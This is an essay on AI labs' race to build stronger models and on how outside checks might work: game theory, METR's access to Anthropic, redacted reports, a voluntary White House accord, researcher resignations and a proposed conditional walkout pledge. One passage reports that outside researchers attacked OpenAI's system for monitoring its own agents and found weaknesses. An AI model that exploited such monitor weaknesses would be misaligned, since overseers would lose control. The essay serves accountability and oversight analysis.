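The dilemma also changes when the labs face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose they agree to slow down, and each will race in every later round if the other cheats. A lab that cheats gains two points immediately, then loses two points in every later round. Keeping the agreement is worthwhile as long as the lab expects, on average, at least one more round. Recursive self-improvement undermines the agreement because a lab that thinks the next model could put it permanently ahead may expect no more rounds.

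OpenAI's experience suggests that a company can pause briefly on its own without falling far behind. It stopped important training for two weeks while its rivals carried on, then launched a model that reporters described as a leap forward. The dilemma may be a good reason for a company not to slow down alone for a year, but it is a weak reason not to take an extra two weeks to check its work.

The dilemma also doesn't excuse a company for opposing rules that would bind its rivals too, because such rules are the standard way out of it. If Alex Bores is right that OpenAI lobbied against compulsory audits, that applies to OpenAI. How the company lobbies on a federal bill will be better evidence of its position than Altman saying he welcomes federal requirements.

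### Letting outsiders look

An agreement between rivals lasts only if each can tell whether the other is keeping it, and Amodei's embedded evaluators are meant to make that possible. Mother Jones reports that six people from METR are to have "employee-like" access to Anthropic's offices and research staff, and that Altman has promised something similar at OpenAI. In October METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. That earlier work was useful, but three weeks of testing one system is much less than the year-round access Amodei described.

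METR has been tougher on AI companies than its critics suggest. They doubt it will be tough on companies it depends on for access, which have also given it free use of their models. Reviewing an Anthropic risk report in May, METR (2026) wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". In November, it concluded that Anthropic's August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

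METR published that criticism on the same day as the results of its 11 weeks at Anthropic. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's researchers saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 key staff. Two Anthropic researchers who knew the subject well also helped them. In a few cases, Anthropic judged information too sensitive to share with METR.

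Scores on Anthropic's index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR estimated that the overall pace had doubled, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed around 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with great uncertainty. Anthropic's employees had guessed in informal polls that the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

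According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected much acceleration, which counts against the suspicion that it went looking for an alarming result. The doubling shows how much speed Anthropic could give up, but it does not show that Anthropic sped up after asking everyone to slow down, because most of the year METR measured came before Amodei's essay.

The public can check very little of this, because Anthropic cut most of the strongest evidence from METR's roughly 100-page report. Under their agreement, METR could say what kind of access it had, that Anthropic had made cuts, and which findings depended on the removed material.

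Anthropic's Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap and make the risks worse. He also said that METR's study began before the embedded evaluators and is separate from them.

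His argument is a good reason to keep the details from rivals, but not from a public official with a duty of secrecy. thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the full report. If Anthropic sent it voluntarily, the company would lose very little commercially and answer much of the criticism.

The August risk report had a similar gap. Anthropic asked one of its models, Mythos 5, to compare a draft with the company's internal records, and published the result. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, one criticism was that Anthropic had entirely cut one of the most informative incidents about whether its models behave as intended. Few companies would publish such a criticism of themselves, but readers still don't know what the incident was.

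METR's uncertainty shows how hard it would be to verify any agreement on speed. If companies promised to improve their models no faster than 1.5 times the old rate, an evaluator whose estimate ran from 1.3 to 3 could not tell whether Anthropic had kept its promise, even with access to nearly everything. Computing power is much easier to measure, but limiting it might miss most of what the companies had agreed to slow, because METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

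The White House accord of 29 September has even weaker checks. President Trump and the heads of six companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The signers included Nvidia and Meta, whose leaders oppose a coordinated slowdown, and Anthropic and OpenAI, whose leaders want one. Because companies on both sides signed, the signatures are almost no help in telling which of them are worried. It would be more revealing if some of them later admitted an auditor who published unwelcome findings.

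### What individuals have given up

Individual researchers can't pause a training run themselves, but they can quit. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, saying he would rather leave than contribute to its race with OpenAI. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested. Few people who were only pretending to be afraid would have given up shares when Anthropic was about to go public.

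How much he gave up is uncertain, because a recent hire probably had far fewer shares than the average employee. He also gained a large audience. Even so, his resignation is much better evidence of sincerity than a signature on the July letter, which Altman said OpenAI had helped to word.

Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and kept his job. He works on alignment, and someone who thinks such work lowers the risk has a good reason to stay, so his staying isn't good evidence that he is less sincere. That reason is weaker for a researcher who shares his estimate of the danger but works on making models more capable.

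A researcher like that may feel that quitting alone would change nothing, which is a smaller version of the companies' prisoner's dilemma. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal posted online, suggests a conditional pledge. Each researcher would promise to stop working on AI capabilities for a set number of months, but only if a set number of employees at every frontier lab made the same promise. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. The labs include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, as well as the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek. The organisers would keep names secret until enough people had signed, but would publish running totals for each lab without naming the lab.

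The pledge would reveal more than an open letter because signers might have to keep it. How much more depends on what they promise and how likely the pledge is to take effect. If a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that enough others will sign, a promise to take three months without pay has an expected cost of less than a week's wages. She might also lose her job, and if she were on an H-1B visa, she would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Requiring fewer signatures for the pledge to take effect would make signing a serious commitment, but it would also deter people from signing.

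The proposal's author thinks that even a failed pledge would be useful, since it would show that researchers are reluctant to act and that governments shouldn't leave safety to the industry. But that would be hard to conclude from a low number of signatures. Researchers might refuse because they aren't worried, fear for their visas, or don't expect a walkout to work. The author would therefore begin with a survey asking employees whether they would sign any version of the pledge and, if not, what was stopping them. The survey would still require verifying, without alerting the labs, that respondents work there, and the author hasn't fully solved that problem.

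A reader of the proposal raised another difficulty, that progress may depend more on computing power and data than on researchers. The author replied that labs still need them, but conceded that researchers may not be able to have a major impact for much longer. If AI takes over more of the research, a walkout will disrupt the companies less each year, and the people who understand the systems best will have less power to stop development.
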